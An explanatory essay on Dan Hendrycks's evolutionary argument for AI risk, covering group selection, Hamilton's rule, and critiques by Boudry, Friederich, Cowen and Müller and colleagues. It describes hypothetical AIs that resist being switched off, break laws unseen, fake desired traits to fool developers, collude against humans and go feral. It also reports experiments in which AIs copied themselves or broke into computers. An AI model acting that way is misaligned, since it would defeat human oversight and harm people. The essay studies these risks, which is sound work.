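# Group selection among AI collectives in Dan Hendrycks's evolutionary argument for AI risk

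## How selection between groups can favour cooperation

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition between companies and between militaries will favour AI agents that behave selfishly. He adds that selection between groups would make those agents cooperative with one another and hostile to humans.

Group selection is the disputed idea in evolutionary biology that a trait can become more common because groups with more of it outdo groups with less, even if it harms the individuals who carry it. Darwin used the idea in 1871 to explain self-sacrifice among humans. He argued that a man ready to die for his comrades would often leave no children, but a tribe with many such men would defeat most other tribes. Whether anything similar could happen among AIs depends first on whether they meet the conditions for natural selection.

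### What natural selection requires

In 1970, the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions under which the make-up of a population normally changes over time. Its members must differ from one another (variation), later members must resemble the earlier ones they derive from (retention, or heredity), and some variants must spread faster than others (differential fitness).

None of these conditions requires genes, and Darwin developed his theory without knowing about DNA. Hendrycks gives web browsers as an example. Browsers differed in their features, each version kept much of the one before, and users moved to whichever worked best. Microsoft retired Internet Explorer in 2022, and its replacement, Edge, runs on the same technology as Google's Chrome. In this wider sense, an entity's fitness is how much others copy, imitate or keep using it compared with its rivals. Retention requires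 only that later versions resemble earlier ones, so nothing has to reproduce.

Lewontin's three conditions are a summary, and *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) examined how well such summaries match the formal models. In an appendix, Hendrycks takes a stricter version from Godfrey-Smith. The trait must vary, it must partly explain why some individuals reproduce more than others, and it must be inherited without bias. The last requirement excludes cases where, for example, tall plants leave more seeds but every seedling ends up slightly shorter than its parent. The two effects can cancel, leaving average height unchanged even though Lewontin's three conditions all hold.

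Groups can also meet the conditions for natural selection. Troops of monkeys differ in how many members give alarm calls. If a troop splits, the new troops will probably resemble it, and a troop with many callers may survive longer. The difficulty is that callers may fare worse than other members of their own troop.

### Why altruists lose inside their own group

Altruism, in the evolutionary sense, is behaviour that lowers the actor's own fitness and raises another's, whatever the motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* uses vervet monkeys to illustrate how natural selection can work against altruism. A monkey that calls out when it sees a predator draws attention to itself, while a silent neighbour hears the warning without taking that risk. Other things being equal, the silent monkey leaves more offspring.

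Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, puts this into a formula. In a population of N individuals, i are cooperators, and each gives up c in fitness to give someone else a benefit b. A cooperator can get help from the other i − 1 cooperators, so its average fitness is b(i − 1)/(N − 1) − c. A non-cooperator can get help from all i of them and gives up nothing, so its average fitness is bi/(N − 1). The non-cooperator's fitness is therefore higher by c + b/(N − 1), however many cooperators there are, and the cooperators' share of the population falls until none remain.

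But the average fitness of the whole population is (b − c)i/N. As long as the benefit exceeds the cost, this average is highest when everyone cooperates and lowest when nobody does. Selection inside a group therefore pushes it towards its least productive state, while a group with many cooperators will outgrow a group with few.

### A worked example

Suppose there are two groups of 100, one with 80 cooperators and the other with 20. Each member would have one offspring by default. A cooperator gives up that offspring, which gives its group five more, shared equally among all members. If p is the share of cooperators in a group, a non-cooperator leaves 1 + 5p offspring and a cooperator leaves 5p. Each offspring has one parent, inherits that parent's behaviour and stays in its group.

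| | First group | Second group | Both groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperators at the start | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Offspring per cooperator | 4 | 1 | 3.4 on average |
| Offspring per non-cooperator | 5 | 2 | 2.6 on average |
| Cooperators among the offspring | 320 of 420 (76.2%) | 20 of 180 (11.1%) | 340 of 600 (56.7%) |

Cooperators do worse than their neighbours in both groups, so their share of each group falls. But their share of the whole population rises from 50% to 56.7%, because most cooperators live in the first group, which produces more than twice as many offspring as the second. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every part of a population reverses in the whole.

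The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, splits the rise into its two parts. In the form that van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, gives, it reads:

w̄ Δp̄ = Cov(w, p) + E(w Δp)

Here each group is one unit. Its fitness w is the average number of offspring per member, p is its share of cooperators, and Δp is the change in that share within the group. A bar marks the average over the whole population, Cov is a covariance, and E is an average.

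The first group leaves 4.2 offspring per member and the second leaves 1.8, for an average of 3. The first group is 1.2 above average in offspring and 0.3 above average in its share of cooperators, and the second is below average by the same amounts. The covariance is therefore 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36. Dividing this by the average fitness of 3 gives +0.12, the part of the change due to selection between groups.

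The within-group part uses each group's fitness multiplied by the change in its share of cooperators. This is 4.2 × (−0.038) in the first group and 1.8 × (−0.089) in the second, both about −0.16, so their average is also −0.16. Dividing by the mean fitness of 3 again gives −0.053. Adding this to the between-group part gives +0.067, the rise in the overall share of cooperators from 50% to 56.7%.

The equation is an identity, true of any population, so it cannot by itself show what caused the change. Martins and Nomura (2026) stress this in *Beyond formal equivalence*, a review of 94 studies. Suppose that a plant with some trait leaves two seeds instead of one, regardless of its neighbours. Patches with more of these plants will produce more seeds, so the equation will show a positive part between groups, even though belonging to a patch made no difference to any plant. Contextual analysis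 can deal with this by estimating the effect of an individual's own trait separately from the effect of its group's composition. In the two-group example, the group does matter, since the effects are −1 for being a cooperator and +5 for living in a group made up entirely of cooperators.

### Why the gain fades

If the two groups keep growing side by side, the cooperators' success does not last. The same arithmetic gives them an overall share of 62.8% in the second generation, 63.6% in the third and 59.6% in the fourth, and the share keeps falling after that. By the third generation the second group has almost no cooperators left and makes up less than 5% of the population, so there is little competition left between the groups. The cooperators' overall share then falls because they are losing ground within the first group.

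Richard Dawkins called this problem "subversion from within". Even a group of only altruists is vulnerable, because a single selfish mutant can out-reproduce the rest. Individuals usually reproduce much faster than groups, which gives such a mutant time to spread. In the 1960s, George Williams and John Maynard Smith persuaded most biologists with arguments like these that group selection was a weak force. It seemed to require small groups of close relatives, little migration, and whole groups that died out or multiplied.

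Cooperation can keep spreading only if differences between groups keep arising. This can happen if groups split, so that a successful one leaves several like itself, or if groups dissolve and form again in a way that tends to bring cooperators together. If everyone were shuffled at random into new groups of 100, nearly all the groups would have about the same share of cooperators, so selection between groups would have little effect.

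### How much benefit is enough

William Hamilton's rule from 1964 gives the best-known answer. Altruism spreads when rb > c, that is, when relatedness times benefit exceeds cost. In the original version, relatedness is the probability that two individuals share a gene by descent: one half for full siblings, one eighth for cousins. J. B. S. Haldane had joked earlier that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins. (Hendrycks states the rule the wrong way round, writing that kin selection happens only when the ratio of cost to benefit is greater than relatedness. It has to be smaller.)

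Hamilton later saw that family ties were only one way of meeting the condition, which depends on the recipients of help being more likely than average to be altruists themselves. In the two-group example, the average cooperator lives in a group that is 68% cooperators, and the average non-cooperator in one that is 32% cooperators. The difference, 0.36, takes the place of relatedness. Multiplying it by the benefit of 5 gives 1.8, which is more than the cost of 1, so cooperators gain. After a random shuffle into groups of 100, the difference would be about 0.01 and the product only 0.05, which is less than the cost.

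This simple version assumes that costs and benefits are the same whoever meets whom, which is often untrue. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two altruists get 11 offspring each, two selfish individuals get 5 each, and in a mixed pair the selfish one gets 20 and the altruist none. Having an altruistic partner therefore gives a selfish individual 15 more offspring but an altruist 11 more, so the rule has no single value of b. If partners resemble each other to a degree r, altruists can invade when rare if r is above 0.45, but once they are common, r must be above 0.6 to keep selfish individuals out. Van Veelen proposes a family of rules for such cases, with Hamilton's original rule among the simplest.

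Nowak's condition for group selection comes from a model that he built with Arne Traulsen. Cooperators help others in their own group, and offspring join the group of their parent. A group that reaches its maximum size may split in two, and when it does, another group dies out. If n is the maximum group size and m the number of groups, cooperation can evolve when

b/c > 1 + n/m

Cooperation therefore evolves most easily when there are many small groups. With 100 groups of at most 10 members, the benefit needs to be only 1.1 times the cost, compared with 11 times for 10 groups of at most 100.

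This result depends on several assumptions. Selection must be weak, meaning that helping makes only a small difference to anyone's reproduction. Splitting must be rare enough that a group usually consists of only one type by the time it splits. The number of groups must be large. The fuller formula quoted in Discover's *Cooperation and multilevel selection* has m − 2 in place of m, so it cannot apply to the two groups above. Migration must also be negligible. Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007) report in *Group selection and kin selection* that migration adds a term to the right-hand side, equal to the migration rate divided by the probability that a full group splits. If migration is ten times as likely as splitting, the required ratio of benefit to cost rises by ten.

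The model also lets every group compete equally with every other, a simplification that *The cancellation effect at the group level* finds throughout the existing models. This helps cooperators because it leaves out local competition. When individuals compete mainly with neighbours who are relatives, the extra offspring that an altruist makes possible crowd out other offspring of the same kind. Lehmann and colleagues note that in some models this completely cancels the benefit of helping.

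### Two meanings of multilevel selection

Biologists now mostly speak of multilevel selection, which acts at once among individuals within groups and among the groups themselves. The philosopher Samir Okasha has done much to clarify that the term covers two processes. In one, the frequency of individuals changes, and groups matter because an individual's group affects how many offspring it leaves. In the other, the frequency of groups changes, and a successful group is one that leaves more descendant groups.

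The worked example is of the first sort because it counts cooperators, and the number of groups stays at two. A honeybee colony that sends out more swarms than its neighbours, each founding a new colony, is an example of the second. Nowak's model has features of both, since groups split and die out but the result is still measured in cooperators. Martins and Nomura report that some theorists doubt these are always separate processes. Still, the evidence for each would be different. For example, a company can grow and run more copies of its AI agents without any other company descending from it.

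### The dispute over kin selection

Biologists also disagree about whether group selection is distinct from kin selection, which is selection for helping relatives. Nowak lists the two as separate mechanisms. Lehmann and colleagues replied by deriving the main result of Traulsen and Nowak's model from kin selection theory alone. Splitting and migration are so rare in that model that all the members of a group descend from one ancestor by the time groups compete. Their relatedness is then at its maximum, so on this view a cooperator that helps its group is helping its kin.

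The dispute intensified in 2010, when Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson wrote in *Nature* that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds". The philosopher Jonathan Birch recounts in *Hamilton's Rule and its Discontents* that more than a hundred biologists defended the theory. Part of the disagreement is over what "kin selection" means. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, which takes Nowak's side, counts kin selection as a mechanism only where animals recognise their relatives and treat them differently. Most kin selection theorists don't require this, since an animal that helps whoever is nearby will often be helping relatives anyway.

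The mathematical equivalence is fairly secure for the simple models, but Martins and Nomura argue that it does not settle what causes what, or which description explains more. In his appendix, Hendrycks mostly avoids the question by considering the information an individual carries instead of the individual. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is altruistic as an individual, but he writes that it is selfish as a carrier of information it shares with its siblings and the queen. For the same reason, he often calls an AI selfish if it is altruistic only towards other AIs.

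## Hendrycks's case that AI groups would turn against humans

Group selection is only a small part of Hendrycks's paper. His main argument is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are right, the most influential AIs will probably be selfish. He discusses group selection afterwards, in reply to readers who might hope that evolution would make AIs cooperative, as it did humans.

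### How competition would hand decisions to AIs

Hendrycks illustrates the first claim with a story, which he presents as speculative. Companies begin by giving AIs small jobs, such as writing emails. The AIs cost less than employees, and after months without an error, managers stop checking their work. Instructions become vaguer, because it takes less effort to ask for a new marketing campaign than to describe every advertisement. To carry these out, an AI may need to spend the company's money, direct other AIs, and hire or fire staff. Companies that hold back lose business to competitors that give AIs this control.

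Governments face the same pressure, and in war it could be stronger. Hendrycks imagines commanders who see a 10% chance of losing control of their autonomous weapons but would certainly lose the war if they held back and the enemy did not. They might rationally accept the risk, even though losing control could end humanity.

Competition also affects which AIs spread. If one company tells its AI agents never to break the law, and another tells its agents not to get caught breaking it, the second company's agents have all the same options plus some illegal ones. They may seldom break the law, but they will do better when doing so is profitable, and other companies will copy them. AIs that are hard to switch off, or that merely appear useful, have a similar advantage because their owners are more likely to keep them.

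Hendrycks's argument does not require anyone to want a dangerous AI. He thinks competition largely dictates which AIs people adopt. Even if some developers build altruistic AIs, he expects less altruistic ones from elsewhere to outcompete them. Eventually, he argues, AIs will design their own successors, many generations could pass within minutes, and the original designers' intentions will stop mattering. Things could go better if one trustworthy laboratory supplied all the world's AI, but he considers that highly improbable.

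Hendrycks retold the story for TIME magazine in *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (2023). In this version, a chief executive gives an AI assistant more and more to do, until the executive's own role is "largely nominal" and "autonomous AI corporations" run the economy. As a present-day example, he says social media platforms keep refining the recommendation algorithms that hold users' attention longest and drop the others, and platforms that refuse to use addictive methods lose to those that do. The essay does not mention kin or group selection, or discuss how competition among the AI corporations would change the AIs inside them.

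### What counts as selfish

By selfishness, Hendrycks means "egoistic or nepotistic behavior which increases propagation, often at the expense of others". This behavior does not require intent or ill will. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite, takes over an ant and makes it climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it. In the same sense, an AI that puts people out of work, or one that says "ouch" and makes people reluctant to turn it off, can be selfish without knowing what a human is.

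The word "nepotistic" matters in this definition because it covers AIs that are altruistic only towards other AIs, as appendix A.2 of the paper makes clear. An AI that shut itself down so that similar AIs could use its computing power would be an altruist in the usual biological sense, but on Hendrycks's information-centred view it would be selfish, like the bee that dies defending its hive.

This lets him predict both that AIs will be selfish and that they will cooperate with one another. It also makes the prediction hard to refute by watching how AIs treat each other, since both cooperation and infighting would fit it. Evidence against it would have to come from AIs that keep helping humans even when this limits their own spread and that of similar AIs.

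In the appendix's argument, helping another AI is selfish only to the extent that the two are alike, so the argument does not imply that every AI would side with every other. Hendrycks writes that an agent may do better to compete with a rival that carries dissimilar information than to collude with it. A successful agent also would not necessarily fill the world with exact copies of itself, since a competitor could then find one weakness that destroyed them all.

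Hendrycks also distinguishes altruism from cooperation. Selfish people often cooperate because both sides gain, or because they fear punishment or would feel guilty if they didn't. He thinks AIs would by default have no such reasons to cooperate with humans, so their selfishness would lead them to compete.

### Why human kinds of cooperation might not extend to AIs

To defend this, Hendrycks goes through the mechanisms that make humans cooperative. One is direct reciprocity, or helping someone who will probably return the favour. In his later textbook, he says the probability of meeting again must be greater than what the helper gives up divided by what they would get back. If the helper gives up 1 unit and would get back 4, for example, helping can be worthwhile when the chance of meeting again is above 25%. If they would get back less than 1, even a certain second meeting isn't enough.

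Hendrycks expects human help to lose its value as AIs overtake people. He points out that humans often cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens, which have little to offer in return. According to *Cooperation*, an online study page for the textbook, AIs may also prefer to deal with other AIs because humans could take much longer to repay a favour.

Indirect reciprocity works through reputation, because people are more willing to help someone known to be helpful. AIs could keep track of one another's reliability, but they would not necessarily care about their reputation among humans. The textbook also suggests that an AI might benefit more from a reputation for ruthlessness, which could frighten others into compliance.

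Hendrycks argues that any moral improvement that came with greater intelligence in AIs would protect humans only if three things were all true: reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans when AIs apply them, and AIs that know them act on them. He doubts that humanity should stake its future on all three. An AI that accepted utilitarianism, for instance, might conclude that replacing humans with AIs would produce more pleasure from the same space and energy.

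### Kin selection and nepotism

In section 3.3 of the paper, on kin and group selection, Hendrycks argues that kin selection would not make AIs kind to humans because the two have little information in common. He writes that humans are "far more closely related to cows than to AIs", and would not want AIs to treat them the way humans treat cows. AIs have much more in common with one another, so kin selection would tend to make them favor other AIs.

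In the paper, Hendrycks reverses Hamilton's rule, requiring the ratio of cost to benefit to be greater than relatedness instead of less. He considers relatedness between humans and AIs close to zero, so almost any costly act of help would meet this reversed condition. His conclusion needs the correct rule, under which such help spreads only if its benefit is enormous compared with its cost. In his lecture slides, Hendrycks says that kin selection fails if the cost of altruism outweighs the "information similarity" between kin, which leaves out the benefit. The textbook gives the rule correctly.

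The textbook also describes a narrower group of relatives. An AI might make back-ups or variants of itself and favor them over "other AIs or humans" when sharing computing resources. Exact copies would have a relatedness of 1, so by Hamilton's rule they should help one another whenever the recipient gains more than the helper loses. Unrelated AIs would be outsiders too, though perhaps less distant ones than humans.

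### Mixed groups and chimpanzee troops

Hendrycks's argument about group selection takes up one paragraph of the paper. In it, he gives a two-part answer to the objection that powerful AIs should tend to cooperate with humans because groups of uncooperative agents generally do worse.

Hendrycks first argues that group selection makes sense only when a group is more effective than "some subset of the group breaking off". If the AIs in a group of AIs and humans could do better on their own, a group made up only of AIs would outcompete the mixed one. Mixed groups can therefore persist only if the humans add value.

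Hendrycks expects that AIs would eventually gain little from cooperating with humans. He estimates that microprocessors run at least a million times faster than neurons, which would give an AI about 11 days of thinking time for every human second. People can keep up only about 100 to 200 meaningful relationships, whereas AIs could maintain thousands or even millions. He grants that humans might be useful at first because they think differently, and a varied group often makes better decisions than one expert. But he compares a later group of AIs and humans to a jury of adults and toddlers, which gains nothing from its variety.

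Hendrycks writes that group selection promotes "in-group benevolence, but inter-group viciousness". Chimpanzees, for example, are often cooperative and even altruistic towards members of their own troop, but merciless towards other troops. He says AIs are more likely to see one another as members of their group, so they will tend to cooperate with each other and compete with humans.

These two parts support different conclusions. If mixed groups lose, AIs gain nothing by including humans, and people may be left without work or influence. Hendrycks's slides use this milder description, "bias against humans by exclusion". The claim that AIs would be vicious toward humans needs more support, and the paper's evidence for it is the comparison with chimpanzees. But a chimpanzee troop's enemies are other chimpanzees, so the comparison alone suggests hostility between groups of AIs. Hendrycks extends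 it to humans by assuming that AIs would see each other as one group, and he gives no separate evidence for this in the passage.

### Which groups would be competing

In the passage on group selection, Hendrycks describes a contest between groups of AIs and groups that include humans. He does not mention companies or nations there, although their rivalry drives the rest of his argument. In his account of delegation, humans run these companies and nations, at least at first, and the competition between them determines which AIs people adopt. Hendrycks does not argue in the paper that companies with quarrelsome AIs would fail, leaving only companies whose AIs work well together.

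In the textbook, Hendrycks imagines a future in which AIs have taken over most human labour and run most companies. Corporations whose AIs work well together produce more, while the others may eventually run out of resources. Each corporation's agents would then form an AI collective, a set of agents that act together and succeed or fail together. This scenario is much closer to the usual models of group selection, for which he gives Nowak's condition.

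In this version, though, an AI collective's rivals are other AI collectives. Humans still enter the argument only through a further claim about whom AIs would see as their own. Hendrycks now makes that claim more cautiously, saying that AIs "may" be more likely to count other AIs as part of their group and that this "could" set them against humans. This version omits the comparison with mixed groups because its scenario begins after AIs have replaced most workers. He also acknowledges that most proposed examples of group selection in nature are highly contested.

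Elsewhere in the same chapter, Hendrycks describes a case in which both sides would include humans. In this scenario, an autonomous AI causes a catastrophe, and most governments want to restrain such systems. Powerful AIs could offer rewards to any state that sided with them. A state might accept, even though all states would be better off if none did, and others might follow as the balance of power shifted. The AIs would gain human allies through reciprocity, but humanity as a whole would be worse off.

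Another part of the textbook uses "levels of selection" to refer to information and whatever carries it. Richard Dawkins viewed organisms as vehicles for their genes, and the textbook extends this view to information in general, including tunes and computer code. Information can spread in ways that harm its carrier. Mitochondrial DNA, for example, passes only from mothers to their offspring, so it can spread by causing an animal to have more daughters, even if the animal's other genes spread less as a result. Similarly, if an agent in an AI collective divides its goal among sub-agents that have aims of their own, the sub-agents might end up working against the whole.

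The textbook's main example of selfishness is subversion from within, as thieves gradually take over a population of foxes that share their food. The example has no rival population, so groups with fewer thieves have no chance to do better. Hendrycks's argument for selfishness thus relies on selection within a group, while his argument for solidarity among AIs relies on selection between groups. He does not estimate which kind of selection would be stronger.

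Hendrycks warns of a world full of AIs locked in perpetual conflict, but elsewhere in the paper he expects AIs to cooperate with one another. These predictions are compatible if AIs cooperate within collectives and the conflict is between collectives. His main conclusion may not depend on whether selection is stronger within groups or between them. Each AI looks after itself if selection within groups is stronger, and after its group if selection between groups is stronger. In either case, it has no evolutionary reason to look after humans unless they contribute something that the successful AIs need.

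### An AI Leviathan

Some of Hendrycks's remedies, such as better training objectives or an artificial conscience that blocks harmful actions, apply to individual AIs. But well-behaved AIs can still produce bad results together, so he also proposes institutions.

Hendrycks's most ambitious proposal is an "AI Leviathan", named after Thomas Hobbes's idea of a collective with a monopoly on the legitimate use of violence. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that humans escaped domination by the strongest individuals by banding together against them, which he called a reverse dominance hierarchy. Weapons helped because they let a weak person defeat a strong one. Hendrycks suggests that AIs with differing objectives could band together in the same way, with help from humans, to stop any AI that tried to seize too much power. He wants developers to build the technical means for this early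 because security is hard to add later, as it has been with the internet.

The textbook gives a numerical example of how a Leviathan could change behaviour. Peace is worth 5 to each side, and a successful attack on a peaceful opponent is worth 10, so a side gains more by attacking. If a Leviathan penalises the attacker by 15, the attack is worth −5 and peace is the better choice.

The Leviathan fails if one AI is stronger than all the rest combined. Hendrycks also warns that cooperation among AIs "would be catastrophic if they decided to collude against humans". The Leviathan depends on AIs working together, yet he has just argued that kin and group selection would make cooperative AIs favour one another over humans. He still thinks it plausible that a group of AIs with differing goals would be less dangerous than a single powerful one.

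He also insists that the Leviathan must not become independent of humans. *Cooperation* likewise requires that the relationship be "symbiotic and transparent". Hendrycks's model is the partnership between corals and algae. The coral gives the algae shelter and compounds they need for photosynthesis, and the algae pass on up to 90% of the organic material they make. Such a partnership requires each side to have something to offer, and he expects that humans will not. People might have to create the dependence artificially, for instance by designing AIs that work properly only when humans are doing well. He expects AIs to evolve a way around this eventually, so it would mainly delay their independence.

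### Removing the competition

If competition makes selfish AIs successful, reducing it would address the problem more directly. Hendrycks ends his paper by urging companies and nations to cooperate in order to "extinguish competitive pressures". He points out that rival states have signed treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that cooperation to limit proliferation has kept several countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. He suggests that a shared fear of AI might help, since outside threats can lead individuals to set aside their differences. This resembles the mechanism he fears among AIs, except that humans would be the ones uniting against a threat.

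In his textbook, Hendrycks gives OpenAI's charter as an example of how companies might reduce competition. The charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious developer that shares its values and appears close to building artificial general intelligence, and to help that developer instead. Another approach would keep some competition but change which AIs succeed. If people selected AIs that faithfully assisted humans, these AIs could spread and hold the more selfish ones in check.

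Each company or country can gain by continuing to race while others slow down. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that major developers backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in September 2026 to slow the pace of AI development. But Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his proposed regulations were received coolly outside his own company. The United States and China agreed the same month to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions made by AI, although Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work.

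## Whether AI companies and their agents evolve by natural selection

Hendrycks needs to show that AIs undergo selection similar to the kind that acts on wild animals, because that is the kind known to produce selfishness. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich doubt that they do. They accept that AIs meet Lewontin's three conditions, but point out that dogs, which people have bred for obedience, meet them too.

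### Degrees of natural selection

Their argument builds on Peter Godfrey-Smith, whose stricter version of Lewontin's conditions appears in Hendrycks's appendix. In a 2009 book, Godfrey-Smith proposed that a process can be more or less Darwinian. He placed evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions, such as how accurately offspring copy their parents' traits and whether only specialised parts reproduce, like the eggs and sperm of animals. Others include whether small changes usually have small effects on fitness, and whether success depends on an individual's own features or on luck.

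Some populations meet Lewontin's conditions only marginally. Slime moulds have no clear divide between generations. Empires grow at different rates, but it is hard to say when one has reproduced.

Boudry and Friederich think it is unclear where AIs belong in this space. When a complex cell copies its DNA, it gets at most about one letter in ten billion wrong, and these errors supply evolution with new variants. Hendrycks does not specify whether new kinds of AI would come from copying errors or designers, or whether they would differ from older ones by small or large steps. Designers seem much more likely to be the source, since computers can copy files perfectly.

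Inheritance also differs. Animals get their genes from their parents, so their family tree has separate branches. AI developers borrow from one another all the time, which tangles the branches, and Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection then "loses traction". This is one of their weaker points, because borrowing can also make evolution faster. Bacteria swap genes between distant lineages too, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes how this helps them become resistant to antibiotics without waiting for the right mutation.

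Boudry and Friederich consider foresight the most important dimension. Engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it, and they decide which versions to keep. Deciding what to keep matters more than predicting what a change will do, because even random variation can lead to desirable results if intelligent people do the selecting.

### AIs as domesticated animals

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. Domestication can reverse the effects of natural selection in the wild. People kill dogs that attack humans, or stop them from breeding, so aggression lowers a dog's fitness.

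Boudry and Friederich argue that AIs are domesticated, in the sense that people decide which systems to build and release. People tend to reject systems that seem deceitful or power-seeking. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing in the wild.

Some domesticated animals are dangerous, such as dogs bred for fighting. An army that selected the deadliest autonomous weapons would also be domesticating them. Boudry and Friederich claim only that the result of domestication depends on what the breeders want.

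They also consider whether competition could force breeders to want the wrong things. This didn't happen in aviation, because passengers cared about safety and regulators insisted on it. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear energy became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy produced, although early critics predicted that competition between suppliers would erode safety.

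Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than reactors because it can fail in many more ways and its designers don't fully understand how it works. But they argue that farmers bred plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing about genes. They sometimes got nasty surprises, such as poisonous potatoes, but their ignorance did not make the selection blind.

One objection to comparing AI development with breeding is that an AI, unlike a crop plant, might work out which traits its developers want and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich call this objection nearly circular, since an AI that hides its selfishness must already be selfish. For natural selection to have produced that selfishness, each generation would have to become slightly more selfish without the designers noticing and reacting. They accept that a deceptive AI could cause a catastrophe in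 some other way, but they would not call it Darwinian.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if people lost control of AI reproduction. AIs that copied themselves without supervision and competed for money and computing power would have "gone feral", and after many generations they might well resist being switched off. Boudry and Friederich add that highly intelligent AIs might plan their own evolution, in which case selection would still not be blind. That would be little comfort to humans, because the AIs would select for what AIs want.

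### Whether competition does the choosing

The economist Tyler Cowen had raised a related objection in April 2023, in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* He wondered why Hendrycks had drawn such extreme conclusions without a formal model, when biology and economics have many such models. Cowen wanted any model to assume that people will, at least at first, spread the AIs that please them, and few people want a ruthless assistant.

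Cowen also wanted it to include contracts that reward AIs for good work. In the standard economic theory, an employer gets the best result from a worker who doesn't mind risk by letting the worker bear all the gains and losses. A worker who dislikes risk needs some protection from losses and so tries less hard, but may still be worth employing. If AIs did no useful work, people might stop investing in them, which would be a form of selection. Such contracts require AIs that value the reward and humans who can enforce the terms, conditions that Cowen assumes only for the early stages.

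Hendrycks anticipated the general objection in appendix A.2 of his paper. He argues that competition severely limits people's choice of which AIs to keep, even though they may appear to be choosing. A company that selects for docility at the expense of profit will lose to one that doesn't. He concludes that "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection", so he sees little use in distinguishing natural selection from artificial selection, in which people do the selecting, as in breeding.

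Hendrycks also argues, on practical grounds, that once companies depend on an AI, it may be too late to select against it. In his view, anyone who thinks natural selection will be negligible has to argue either that it will not occur at all or that AIs will adapt slowly, come in few kinds and face little competition.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that human choice alone will keep AIs docile. But it doesn't show that competition rewards selfishness, which is what Boudry and Friederich dispute. Airlines competed fiercely and still became safer. Passengers avoid an airline whose planes crash, but a factory's customers may not care that it pollutes a distant river. If a company's AI breaks the law without getting caught, its customers have no reason to leave. Hendrycks's argument is therefore strongest for harms that fall on people other than the customers or that go unnoticed.

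The two sides also mean different things by "selfish". Boudry and Friederich mean that an AI has its own survival among its unconditional goals. For Hendrycks, an obedient AI that puts people out of work can be selfish without having that goal. A world of docile AIs would therefore refute the prediction that Boudry and Friederich attack, but it might still confirm the one Hendrycks makes. They regard his broader usage as unhelpful for domesticated species. Saying that the genes of cocker spaniels manipulate humans by making the dogs cute, for example, explains nothing that the breeders' preferences don't already explain.

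### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels draw a similar distinction. They use "breeder" for scenarios in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" for those in which selection arises from an open environment. An early example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there without anyone designing them, although the programs could not leave the simulation.

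Müller and colleagues believe that AI development is moving towards the ecosystem end. They cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, which takes a coding agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite it, and tests the new version. The agents also get better at rewriting themselves. Boudry replied in Quillette in May 2026 with *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the version on his own site, he points out that an agent's chance of having offspring depends mainly on its scores in two programming tests that people chose. That makes the system a breeder scenario, however much of the work it does by itself.

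Müller and colleagues also object to the comparison with farm animals. Breeders select cows for milk, which doesn't make them harder to control, whereas developers select AIs for intelligence, which might make them harder to control. Boudry answers that chess computers have far surpassed humans without becoming harder to control. But a chess computer can only choose chess moves, while people give AI agents access to files, bank accounts and other computers.

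Another disagreement concerns how many people do the selecting. Anyone can copy and modify an AI whose developer has published it, and Müller and colleagues think this resembles ecology more than farming. Even if a laboratory selects for docility, a social media platform may select for the ability to hold attention and a criminal for skill at hacking. Boudry replies that dog breeding was never centralised either, and that breeders with different tastes produce different dogs instead of one dangerous kind. This reply works as long as the selectors' tastes differ, but if most users want profit, many selectors could still push AIs in the same direction.

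In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry added that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cited experiments in which AIs copied themselves without an explicit instruction, or broke into other computers to do so. They wrote that evolution had not produced this ability, but that the ability makes an ecosystem scenario possible.

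In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that AIs only appear to deceive people. A moth with false eyes on its wings leaves more offspring if it fools a bird, but a deployed language model's future does not depend on whether it fools anyone. This argument is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that laboratories select against deception by retraining models that show it. If they do, being caught affects which traits survive, and undetected deception has an advantage.

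According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and his co-authors call for complete and centralised human control over AI reproduction, and Boudry supports banning the release of self-replicating agents. They disagree about how bad a failure of control would be. An incomplete attempt to wipe out feral AIs would favour those best at escaping, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this but expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a real catastrophe.

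### Whether companies have descendants

So far the dispute has been about individual AIs. Selection between AI collectives also requires the companies or nations that run them to differ in lasting ways that affect their success.

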